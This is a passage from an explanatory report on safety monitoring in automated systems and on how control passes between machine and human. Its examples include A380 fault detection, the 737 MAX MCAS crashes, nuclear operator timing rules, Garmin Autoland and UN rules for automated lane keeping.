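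The Airbus A380 uses this method on its control surfaces, the movable panels that steer the aircraft. An electronic fault can make a panel oscillate and put heavy loads on the structure. The flight computer predicts the panel's position from a model of its hydraulic actuator and subtracts the prediction from the measured position to get a residual. It then splits the residual into frequency bands and counts how often the residual swings past the threshold in alternating directions, so a single jolt does not trigger an alarm.

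The threshold can't be much smaller than the model's errors. On one A380 flight with no fault, the residual for an elevator often exceeded 0.3 degrees during the first five minutes, when the elevator was moving quickly. A threshold of 0.3 degrees would have caused many false alarms, so the monitor could detect only larger oscillations. In simulations with recorded flight data, engineers tried a model that kept re-estimating the air load on the elevator and the damping of its actuator, to reduce the residual and allow a lower threshold.

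Schulte uses "model-based" in a different sense when he compares two approaches to spacecraft fault protection. His models describe the states a component can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A camera's power switch, for example, may be open, closed, tripped open by excessive current, or failed in either position. The monitor infers the switch's state from commands and measurements, and the response depends on that state.

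Systems usually detect off-nominal events with rules. Each rule tests some measurements, and a violation starts a response that engineers chose in advance. Schulte acknowledges that rules have worked for decades and are fairly easy to understand and test, but they become hard to manage as they accumulate. NASA's Dawn mission to the asteroid belt had more than 250 monitors and more than 250 command sequences, some of which could switch others on or off. Its engineers listed them in a spreadsheet and needed a separate program to check their logic. A single rule can also be complicated. One that Schulte quotes combines the mission phase, a voltage, two status codes and either of two battery pressures, each of which counts only if its own status is good. When such a rule triggers, engineers may not know whether a device has failed or was only unable to do what the mission needed at that moment.

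The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared rules and state machines for Solar Probe Plus, the mission that later became Parker Solar Probe. Its engineers found that both could express all the fault protection they wanted. They favoured state machines, which Schulte attributes to advantages such as diagrams that reviewers can follow and easier handling of responses with several decision points. The laboratory still chose rules because they had a long record in flight. Schulte was developing a state-machine system himself, so his preference for them is unsurprising. The comparison supports the claim that engineers can check state machines more easily, but it did not show that state machines detect more faults.

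### Monitoring the operational design domain

A car with no faults can still drive out of its ODD, so an automated car also needs to monitor its surroundings. It can easily compare its position with a map of permitted roads, and its speed with a limit. Rain, fog and glare are harder to check because the car has to infer them, for instance from a rain sensor or from how far away its cameras can detect lane markings. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and to respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

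A monitor can detect unsafe combinations of conditions by calculating the safety margin instead of checking each condition separately. The invented traffic jam feature above could see 30 metres in low sun but needed 42 metres to stop on a wet road at 37 mph. A monitor that compared those two distances would reject the combination. It could also calculate that, with the same reaction time and braking, the car could stop within 30 metres from about 30 mph, so the car could slow down and continue.

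The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Cameras give some evidence of how far the car can see, but the car can't measure the grip of the road ahead until it brakes, and an estimate based on rainfall will be wrong on a patch of ice.

### Learned components and unfamiliar inputs

Many automated systems recognise objects with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Such systems need another kind of monitor because a basic classifier assigns one of its known labels to any image, even if it shows something that was not in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs. One common method flags an input if the network's confidence in its label is low. Another flags it if the network's internal representation of it is far from those of the training examples. Engineers set the threshold for either method, often so that 95 per cent of familiar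 inputs pass.

Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both methods measure the wrong thing. Low confidence may only mean that a familiar input is ambiguous, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. One that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains a feature that normally distinguishes the two animals. They found that combining the methods, or using larger models and more data, did not remove the problem.

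A detector built from a network that has only learned to tell familiar classes apart can still catch many strange inputs, but a low anomaly score from it is weak evidence that an input is familiar. Adding a check that does not depend on the network's label is safer. For example, a car's laser scanner can show that something solid is in the lane even if the network cannot classify it.

The monitor can also be a learned program. Schulte unbalanced a propeller on a six-rotor drone with electrical tape, trained a classifier on vibration measurements, and showed in a flight test that the classifier detected the vibration. This method is useful for finding faults that engineers can reproduce beforehand, but it gives less reason for confidence about faults that were not in the training data.

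### Missed events and false alarms

Lowering a threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. If the real event is rare, even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false ones. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of events but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours the results would be:

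| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Event (100 hours)** | 99 | 1 |
| **No event (99,900 hours)** | 999 | 98,901 |

There are 1,098 alarms and only 99 are real, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 9 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, where *E* is the event and *A* is an alarm:

P(*E* | *A*) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Improving the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent of hours.

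These alarms are still informative, because the chance of an event is 9 per cent after an alarm, up from 0.1 per cent before it. Whether to act on them depends on how burdensome the response is. If acting always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile on average when the harm is more than about ten times as bad as a needless response. Glancing at a gauge easily meets that condition, but ending a space mission may not. Melcher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to abort triggers. A trigger with too many false positives loses missions, one with too many false negatives does little to protect the crew, and engineers should consider leaving out either kind.

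In the example, the supervisor gets an alarm about every 91 hours, and roughly ten out of eleven are false. The supervisor will probably learn to expect false alarms and may check more slowly or less thoroughly, even when the alarm is real, because it looks the same as the others. A very reliable system can also make people less attentive. Frost, Goebel and Celaya note in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* that people who rely on a computer to reach its goals may stop attending to signs of trouble. Reducing false alarms therefore helps but doesn't guarantee an alert supervisor, and people detect rare failures less reliably than common ones.

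Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If two monitors like the one in the example make errors independently, they will both catch an event about 98 per cent of the time and both raise a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of hours. About 91 per cent of the joint alarms would then be real, although the pair would miss twice as many events as one monitor. Hogan recommends independent detections when a mistaken response would be severe, such as an irreversible switch of hardware. The benefit shrinks quickly if the monitors share a source of error. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms had a shared cause, fewer than half of the joint alarms would be real.

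### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when software acts on a single faulty measurement. The aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual conditions, such as near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of software, to correct this. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

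The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read too high. The FAA's summary of its review of the aircraft (2020) describes how MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots countered with the electric trim switches. Releasing a switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a false reading also set off MCAS, killing 157 people.

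Near-stalls are rare in airline flying, so even an uncommon sensor fault can account for a large share of MCAS activations. In the Lion Air crash, a persistence period would not have helped because the false reading was constant, but a comparison with the other sensor would have revealed the error. Sources differ on its cause. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, attributes the 21-degree error to the sensor's installation the day before. The FAA quotes the Indonesian report, which traces the error to an earlier repair and adds that investigators could not establish whether anyone had tested the sensor properly after installing it.

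A warning that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Other warnings did go off, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that crews facing several alarms at once had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, quoted in the magazine Aerospace America, found that multiple alerts can increase workload and that in these accidents the combination did not prompt the pilots to perform the correct procedure immediately. A monitor can therefore cause a false response in the machine while the other alerts it sets off make the real fault harder for people to identify.

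The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle rises, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to manoeuvre. The warning that the sensors disagree now works on every aircraft. With two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it by majority, as the A330's computers can with three airspeed sources. Losing MCAS is tolerable because airliners do not normally fly in the conditions where it matters.

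The FAA certified the original design, so its summary is a better source on how MCAS worked than on why the FAA approved it. According to Bellamy (2019), the Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the sensor, pilot training and reporting, the design of MCAS, and failures in overseeing its certification.

### What a monitor does not measure

The 737 MAX already had a second sensor, and using it was enough to expose the first one's error. Other deviations don't affect any quantity that a monitor checks. Hogan describes a spacecraft whose central data unit sent a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that it was working. The monitor checked that the signal arrived but ignored the values in it. Analysts found that a short circuit could corrupt the spacecraft's attitude and power data while the heartbeat continued. The software might then have replaced healthy sensors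 and actuators but never the unit corrupting their data, and a single fault could have left the spacecraft out of control.

Adding checks improves detection but can't make it complete. In a note on fault recovery for crewed spacecraft, NASA accepts that some catastrophic faults will not be detected or isolated in time.

A system can reduce the risk of its sensors failing together by measuring the same thing in different ways. A spacecraft can find its orientation from the stars, the Sun, the Earth or the local magnetic field, and a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the others. Identical sensors, such as the A330's pitot probes, are more likely to fail together.

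Engineers can also monitor effects instead of causes. A check on whether a spacecraft is turning too fast will detect a stuck thruster, a software error or a fault that nobody thought of, though it may not show which one occurred. Such checks only work if the measurements are sound. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was meant to approach because, according to Schulte, software errors had made its distance estimate inaccurate.

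Independent monitors address that weakness because they are separate from the systems they check. NASA recommends monitoring critical automation independently and using backup software that differs from the main program, especially in its requirements and tests. On the revised 737 MAX, a monitor across the two flight computers can detect and stop a wrong stabiliser command from either, so safety no longer depends on how quickly the pilots react. A watchdog timer is a circuit that raises an alarm when a processor stops sending a regular signal. Hogan recommends putting it on a different board from the processor and giving it its own power supply.

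Finally, designers can choose a conservative default for when measurements conflict or make no sense, such as putting a spacecraft into safe mode or slowing a car down. The monitor does not have to identify the problem, but the system will sometimes interrupt normal operation when nothing is wrong, as with false alarms. A default may also be dangerous if the system has misread the situation, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 classified a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath.

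## How control is assigned to the machine or the human

When a monitor detects a deviation, either a person or the machine has to respond. Designers mostly decide which one in advance, when they write the software, procedures and operating rules. Existing systems follow at least four patterns, and in three of them the machine responds first to an off-nominal event.

### Abilities and levels

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues judged people better than machines at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines better at speed, force, repetition and calculation. Fitts's list compares one ability at a time, but an event can need several at once. The list seems to support the rule of thumb that people should handle off-nominal events, because these appear to need improvisation and judgement,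 but a pilot who loses an engine just after take-off has to judge the situation and respond within seconds.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with ten levels of automation. At the first level, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto. At the tenth, it decides and acts without regard to the person. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on autonomous ships, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) point out that the person is effectively in control up to the sixth level and the automation from the seventh. At the sixth level, the person's control depends on having enough time to veto. If the computer allows five seconds and the person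 needs twenty to understand the suggestion, the person can't make an informed decision in time.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued in 2000 that a single level of automation could not describe a system that automates some parts of a task and leaves others to a person. They divided tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, automates the first three, while on most airliners the pilot still flies the manoeuvre. The three researchers advised caution about automating risky decisions but made an exception for situations that leave a person no time to respond, which include a large share of off-nominal events.

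Boy's point about rigid automation outside its validity space explains why people stay in the system. The same problem arises in his account of planned air traffic, where every aircraft follows a path that controllers know in advance. If a storm closes an airport, for example, many of these paths become useless at once and somebody has to invent new ones. This is a strong argument for having a person available, but it does not show that the person should act first.

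### The person is the fallback

Some automated cars come closest to the rule of thumb. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a standard from an association of engineers, defines six levels of driving automation. The levels differ largely in who performs the fallback, which means either taking over the driving or bringing the car to a minimal risk condition after a failure or when the car leaves the ODD. The 2021 edition that replaced this one assigns the fallback in the same way.

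| Level | What the feature does | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | The driver, who is already driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its ODD | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its ODD | The system |
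| 5 | Does all the driving on any road that a person could drive | The system |

At Level 1 or 2 a person is driving the whole time, so a failure only gives that person more to do. Level 3 is different because the person may have stopped watching the road. In SAE International's example, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. It prompts the person to take over, and the person steers around the wreckage. The feature has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt.

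The person must sometimes act without a request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows the 2021 edition, requires them to respond to an evident failure in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, which the automated system may not report. A Level 3 feature may sometimes perform the fallback itself. According to FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), it might pull on to an empty hard shoulder when there is one and need the person when there isn't. The feature is still Level 3 because it can't guarantee a safe stop every time.

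Even at Level 3, the system deals with many off-nominal events. If another car cuts in sharply, the system has to brake or steer by itself, because avoiding crashes is part of the driving it has taken on. It hands over control when it can't handle an event and the event develops slowly enough for the person to take over.

This arrangement spares the manufacturer from automating every rare situation. Rødseth and Wennersberg make the same economic case for ships, where an operator on shore will be available anyway and can handle the complicated cases. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly's *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* calls the person who stands by to intervene a "safety function". The paper warns that designers often do not show that this person will intervene reliably, and that they cannot answer every hazard with "the operator will prevent that". It advises starting a safety analysis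 without any operator who is there purely for safety, and adding one only where the analysis shows a need.

### The machine acts first and the person later

Nuclear regulators have largely followed that advice. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, automatic systems should handle a fast-acting fault for about 30 minutes without help from the operators. The safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, should not rely on anything the operators do in that time.

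People are most likely to make errors just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. ONR treats the 30-minute figure as a design principle that pushes designers to build large enough safety systems, for instance with enough cooling water to last the period. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need.

Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. They can start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and they can step in if one fails. However, they should not be able to switch off or weaken a working system while the signal to run it is still active. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the danger. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. A few minutes later the operators cut back the flow, because a misleading instrument reading led them to believe that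 the reactor's cooling system held too much water. The system was actually losing water, and part of the core melted.

Regulators differ on when to start counting the time operators have before they must act. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts 30 minutes from the event itself, while ONR counts from when the operators receive an indication of it. If detection took five minutes, operators would have five more minutes under ONR's rule. IAEA guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

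ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already handling the load, faces few possible faults and can always respond by stopping. The 30-minute convention applies only up to design basis accidents. For severe accidents, analysts use their best estimate of when operators could act, but ONR urges considerable caution because operators have met such events only in exercises. Automatic systems therefore handle the off-nominal events that designers have analysed most thoroughly, while people play a larger role in rarer and more severe ones.

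### The machine takes over from the person

In the patterns above, the machine is in control when the trouble starts or takes its first steps automatically. Some systems are instead built for cases where a person is flying and the off-nominal event is that the person is no longer flying safely.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force has released footage of one recovery in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a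 hard turn and the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive while his instructor shouted at him to recover.

Fighter pilots dive steeply and fly low on purpose. A system that stepped in early would interrupt normal flying, and pilots would switch it off. The designers therefore made the system wait until almost the last moment when recovery is possible. This keeps false alarms rare, but a warning alone would often come too late, so the system has to fly the recovery itself.

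Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly it. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system was first certified in 2020 and is on more than 15 aircraft models. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

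Autoland's first reported emergency use, on 20 December 2025, didn't quite match its purpose. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes two pilots flying a twin-engine Beechcraft from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet, and they put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged because of the pressure loss, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there safely.

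Both pilots were conscious throughout. Their company says the system is all-or-nothing, and that the pilots chose to leave it engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The machine therefore had control authority, but the pilots could have taken it back and remained responsible for the flight.

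Meanwhile the system was announcing "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. The tower controller assumed the aircraft had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The announcement was wrong because the system had measured cabin pressure, not whether the pilots were conscious. Cabin pressure was a sensible substitute, since people without oxygen at that height stop thinking clearly within minutes.

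The accounts of the pilots' reasoning and of the system's performance come largely from companies with an interest in them. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, knew of only one recorded real-world activation as of mid-October 2026. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of the same record. For now, most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability has to come from the test flights behind its certification.

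### The machine keeps control

A Level 4 car does not need a person ready to take over. In SAE International's example, a driverless car in a city centre has a failure that affects its driving. It turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help. A person may drive it afterwards, for instance to clear it from the road, but the car has already dealt with the immediate danger.

The drawback is that the machine needs a response to every off-nominal event within its ODD, including events that nobody anticipated. Engineers can't write a separate response for each, so they rely on a conservative default such as stopping, which carries the risk seen in the Cruise robotaxi incident.

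Designers also have to decide how easily a person can take control back, and their choice reflects whether they think the person or the machine is more likely to be wrong. A Level 4 car may let its occupant drive, or its makers may rule this out because a sudden takeover can itself cause a crash. NASA's *SWE-134*, a set of requirements for safety-critical and mission-critical software, requires at least two independent actions for an operator to override a software function. This guards against accidental overrides but leaves the final decision with the operator. The nuclear rule is stricter, because an operator can't stop a working safety system while the signal persists, even when sure that it should stop.

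### The time budget

Much of the difference between the four patterns comes down to time. A person can be the fallback only if all the steps of the response fit into the time before harm occurs:

time to detect + time to alert + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The machine usually performs the first two steps and the person the other three. "Time to act" must include the equipment's response, such as the distance a car needs to stop. The same limit applies to a machine that responds by itself, though it may understand and decide in milliseconds. Under NASA's guidance on its requirement for a timely response, the response must be complete, not merely under way, before the hazard would occur. The software may correct the fault and carry on, or put the system into a safe state with fewer functions.

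Rødseth and Wennersberg express the rule for ships as *T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>. *T*<sub>MR</sub> is the maximum time an operator needs to understand the situation well enough to take control safely. *T*<sub>DL</sub> is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. The time people need varies widely.

| Who has to respond | Time needed |
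|---|---|
| Driver of an automated car | About 7 seconds |
| Operator who supervises ships from a control centre on shore | Under a minute |
| Ship's crew who are asleep on board | About 20 minutes |
| Staff in a reactor control room | 30 minutes, by convention |
| Controllers on Earth, for a spacecraft at Mars | 6 to 44 minutes for the signals alone |

The first figure comes from driving experiments that Rødseth and Wennersberg cite, and their two figures for ships are rough estimates. Seven seconds is therefore a rough guide, and a driver who has fallen asleep would need far longer.

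At 37 mph, the top speed of the traffic jam feature described earlier, a car covers about 115 metres in seven seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has little more than a second, so the machine must respond. If a map shows that the permitted stretch of motorway ends in 500 metres, the person has about 30 seconds. One car can thus assign control differently for two events on the same trip. The car must request a handover at least 115 metres, plus the distance the person needs to act, before the ODD ends. Rødseth and Wennersberg call the smaller region where there is still time to hand over the "constrained autonomy domain".

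The same calculation applies at sea. A ship at 15 knots covers five nautical miles in 20 minutes. If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by ten nautical miles in that time, so the crew could safely sleep only if the automation could detect the other ship from more than ten nautical miles away. Rødseth and Wennersberg think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

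Distance makes the problem worse in space. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, depending on where the planets are. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover in February 2021, the delay was about 11 minutes and the descent through the atmosphere took about seven. By the time controllers received word that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground, so no one on Earth could have been its fallback. Once a rover is parked on level ground, the delay is the same, but a stuck wheel can wait for days without causing harm, and the engineers on Earth are the best people to deal with it.

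The nuclear timeline is the most careful version of this calculation. In an invented example, a plant must have a pump running within 40 minutes of a fault. The alarm comes after one minute, operators could diagnose the fault in another 12, and starting the pump takes five. Under the British convention, analysts can't count on any operator action until 30 minutes after the alarm, so they assume the pump starts at minute 36, four minutes before the deadline. If the diagnosis took 36 minutes instead of 12, they would have to use the longer time. The pump would then start at minute 42, and the plant would fail the test.

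The designers could then shorten the response time, by automating the pump or making the alarm easier to diagnose, or lengthen the time to harm, for example with a larger water tank. Slowing a car down in fog and fitting a longer-range radar to a ship also give a person more time, so the time budget is partly a design choice.

Having enough time to respond does not make a person a good fallback. ONR tells its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one. Training, the clarity of procedures and the layout of the controls also matter. An unconscious pilot can't respond even with an hour of fuel left, so Autoland makes sense even though the emergencies it handles develop slowly. The pilots over Colorado had time to fly the aircraft themselves but let the machine continue, so the time budget alone does not explain their choice.

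The budget also does not indicate whether the machine has a useful response. A person can try to work out what to do if an unanticipated event develops slowly, but if it develops in seconds, the person has no time and the machine has no specific plan. None of the four patterns handles that case well. Designers can only make it rarer or rely on a general response, such as braking, that may not fit.

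### Scales for spacecraft

Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, define six levels, modelled on those for cars, in which spacecraft take on more of the handling of failures step by step. At Level 0 the ground commands everything except entry into safe mode, which the spacecraft does by itself when it detects an anomaly. At Level 1 it reports its condition and surroundings to the ground, and at Level 2 it forecasts risks and suggests remedies. At Level 3 it may act on its own faults and risks without approval, but it must still submit its mission plans for approval. At Level 4 it carries out those plans by itself, and at Level 5 it also sets its own mission parameters.

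This order is nearly the reverse of the rule of thumb. The machine gets authority over emergencies first and over routine mission work only later. That makes sense for a spacecraft that may be out of contact when a fault occurs, because a draining battery may need a response before operators can approve one, while a plan for next week's photographs can wait for approval.

Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* gives a different order for space missions, in a table of levels from 0 to 10. The table comes from NASA's Ames Research Center and draws on a US government framework for unmanned systems. Level 2 is full automation of nominal operations, in which the spacecraft runs a sequence of commands prepared in advance. Level 3 adds scripted responses to failures, and safe mode if the spacecraft needs it. At Level 4 the spacecraft can compensate for control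 failures and plan its own trajectory, and at Level 5 it can adjust that plan to its current condition. The higher levels mostly concern cooperation among several vehicles.

The two scales therefore disagree about a spacecraft that can enter safe mode by itself but needs the ground for everything else. Baker and Phillips place it at Level 0, while Bajwa's table lists safe mode three levels higher. Both placements are defensible, because safe mode is simple to build but is also a response to failure. But readers can't tell from a level number alone what the spacecraft does when something breaks.

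### What the levels leave out

Automation scales usually describe nominal operation better than off-nominal events. Sheridan and Verplank's levels specify who chooses and who acts while the automation works, but not what happens when it fails. The SAE scale handles failure better, because Levels 3 and 4 differ only in who must be able to perform the fallback. But it excludes systems that intervene only briefly, such as automatic emergency braking, because they don't perform part of the driving on a sustained basis. A Level 0 car may therefore take control from its driver when a crash is imminent. An equivalent scale for fighter aircraft would exclude Auto GCAS for the same reason.

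The levels also describe the role that the designers intended. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. A level therefore helps establish who should have been paying attention, but not whether anyone was. It also does not specify how much time a person has to take over. "At least several seconds" could mean four seconds or twelve, and the difference may determine whether the person can take over at all.

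Rødseth and Wennersberg would drop levels of autonomy. In their view, a machine is autonomous in given conditions only if people can trust it to work there without attention. The same ship's autopilot is autonomous on an empty sea, automatic among obstacles, and autonomous again if it has a radar that warns the operator early enough. They replace the levels with modes that depend on the time budget. When the automation can be predicted to operate safely for longer than the operator needs to respond, the operator may do other work. When that period can't be predicted, the operator has to keep watching.

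The yes-or-no definition is too blunt to describe how much work a machine takes over, and the levels still help engineers and lawmakers discuss that. The modes are more useful for deciding who responds to an off-nominal event, however, because they apply to one process in one set of conditions. A ship's fire protection may have to be autonomous for the whole voyage while its navigation is autonomous only in open water, a difference that a single level for the ship would hide.

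## How control passes from the machine to a human

When a person is the fallback, some time passes between the machine detecting a problem and the person taking over. On an airliner this delay can be almost zero. The Jetstar pilots had control as soon as the autopilot disconnected, which worked because they were already watching their instruments. The driver of a Level 3 car may be reading email, so the car has to keep driving while the driver gets ready.

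A handover in a car therefore goes through several states, starting with a trigger such as a failure or the end of the ODD. The car issues a transition demand, its formal request that the driver take control, and strengthens the warning if the driver does not react. It gives up control only after checking that the driver has taken over. If nobody takes over, it reduces the risk by itself, usually by stopping. Throughout the drive, it also checks that someone is available to respond.

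The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets times for these steps. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited cars to 60 km/h (United Nations, 2020). Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

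### What triggers a handover

A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway. The car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, it covers about 361 metres in the ten seconds it must normally give the driver. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for such a stop, takes another 163 metres. The car must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently.

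An unplanned event is very likely to happen at some point, but the system can't know about it in advance. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. In the terms used so far, these are anticipated off-nominal events. The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event or any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation.

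The driver can also trigger a transition demand, for example by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the belt or pressing the accelerator. The car counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, each within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

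Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered both signs. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this, then give a 15-second warning and a 10-second transition demand. It could travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay is dangerous only if something happens that it cannot handle alone.

ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sorts a system's limits by how much warning they allow. The car can announce a long-term limit, such as an exit, well in advance. A mid-term limit, such as a construction site, leaves the driver a certain amount of time to take over, and ISO considers such limits central to Level 3. A short-term limit requires the driver to act immediately, which is only reasonable if the driver has been watching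 the road, as at Level 2. The report also describes silent failures, which the system doesn't recognise and so can't announce with a transition demand.

### The ten seconds

| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and suspends entertainment on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
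| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins its own stop | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 seconds (60 km/h) or 19 seconds (130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 201 m | 524 m |

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but it can brake for something in the road during that time. If it is travelling at 130 km/h and a blocked lane comes into view 200 metres ahead, it would get there in five and a half seconds, so it has to slow down while it is still asking the driver to take over. The regulation allows this, and also requires the car to choose a speed at which it can always stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

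The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, such as a loss of power or braking, after which the car may begin its own stop immediately. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which failures count. A separate rule covers imminent collisions, defined as those the car can't avoid without braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. The car must then brake as hard as necessary or swerve, and it carries on driving afterwards. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed.

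The person receives control only for the slower events, as one would expect from the time budget. These include nominal events, such as reaching the right exit.

Taking over also has conditions. During a transition demand, the system may switch off when the driver holds the wheel and steers, brakes or accelerates enough to override it, or when the driver holds the wheel and the car detects that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car must not then switch automatically to a lesser assistance feature that keeps steering, because the driver might not realise which of the two systems was in control. Automatic emergency braking stays on, and the car may fade out its steering support gradually.

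### What the 2026 rules add

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the UN forum adopted in June, were not yet in use in early October 2026. A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to No. 185, which fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The technical regulation does not take effect automatically. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and a country that decides it can't do so explains why in writing.

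The new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, reports that a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no one is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

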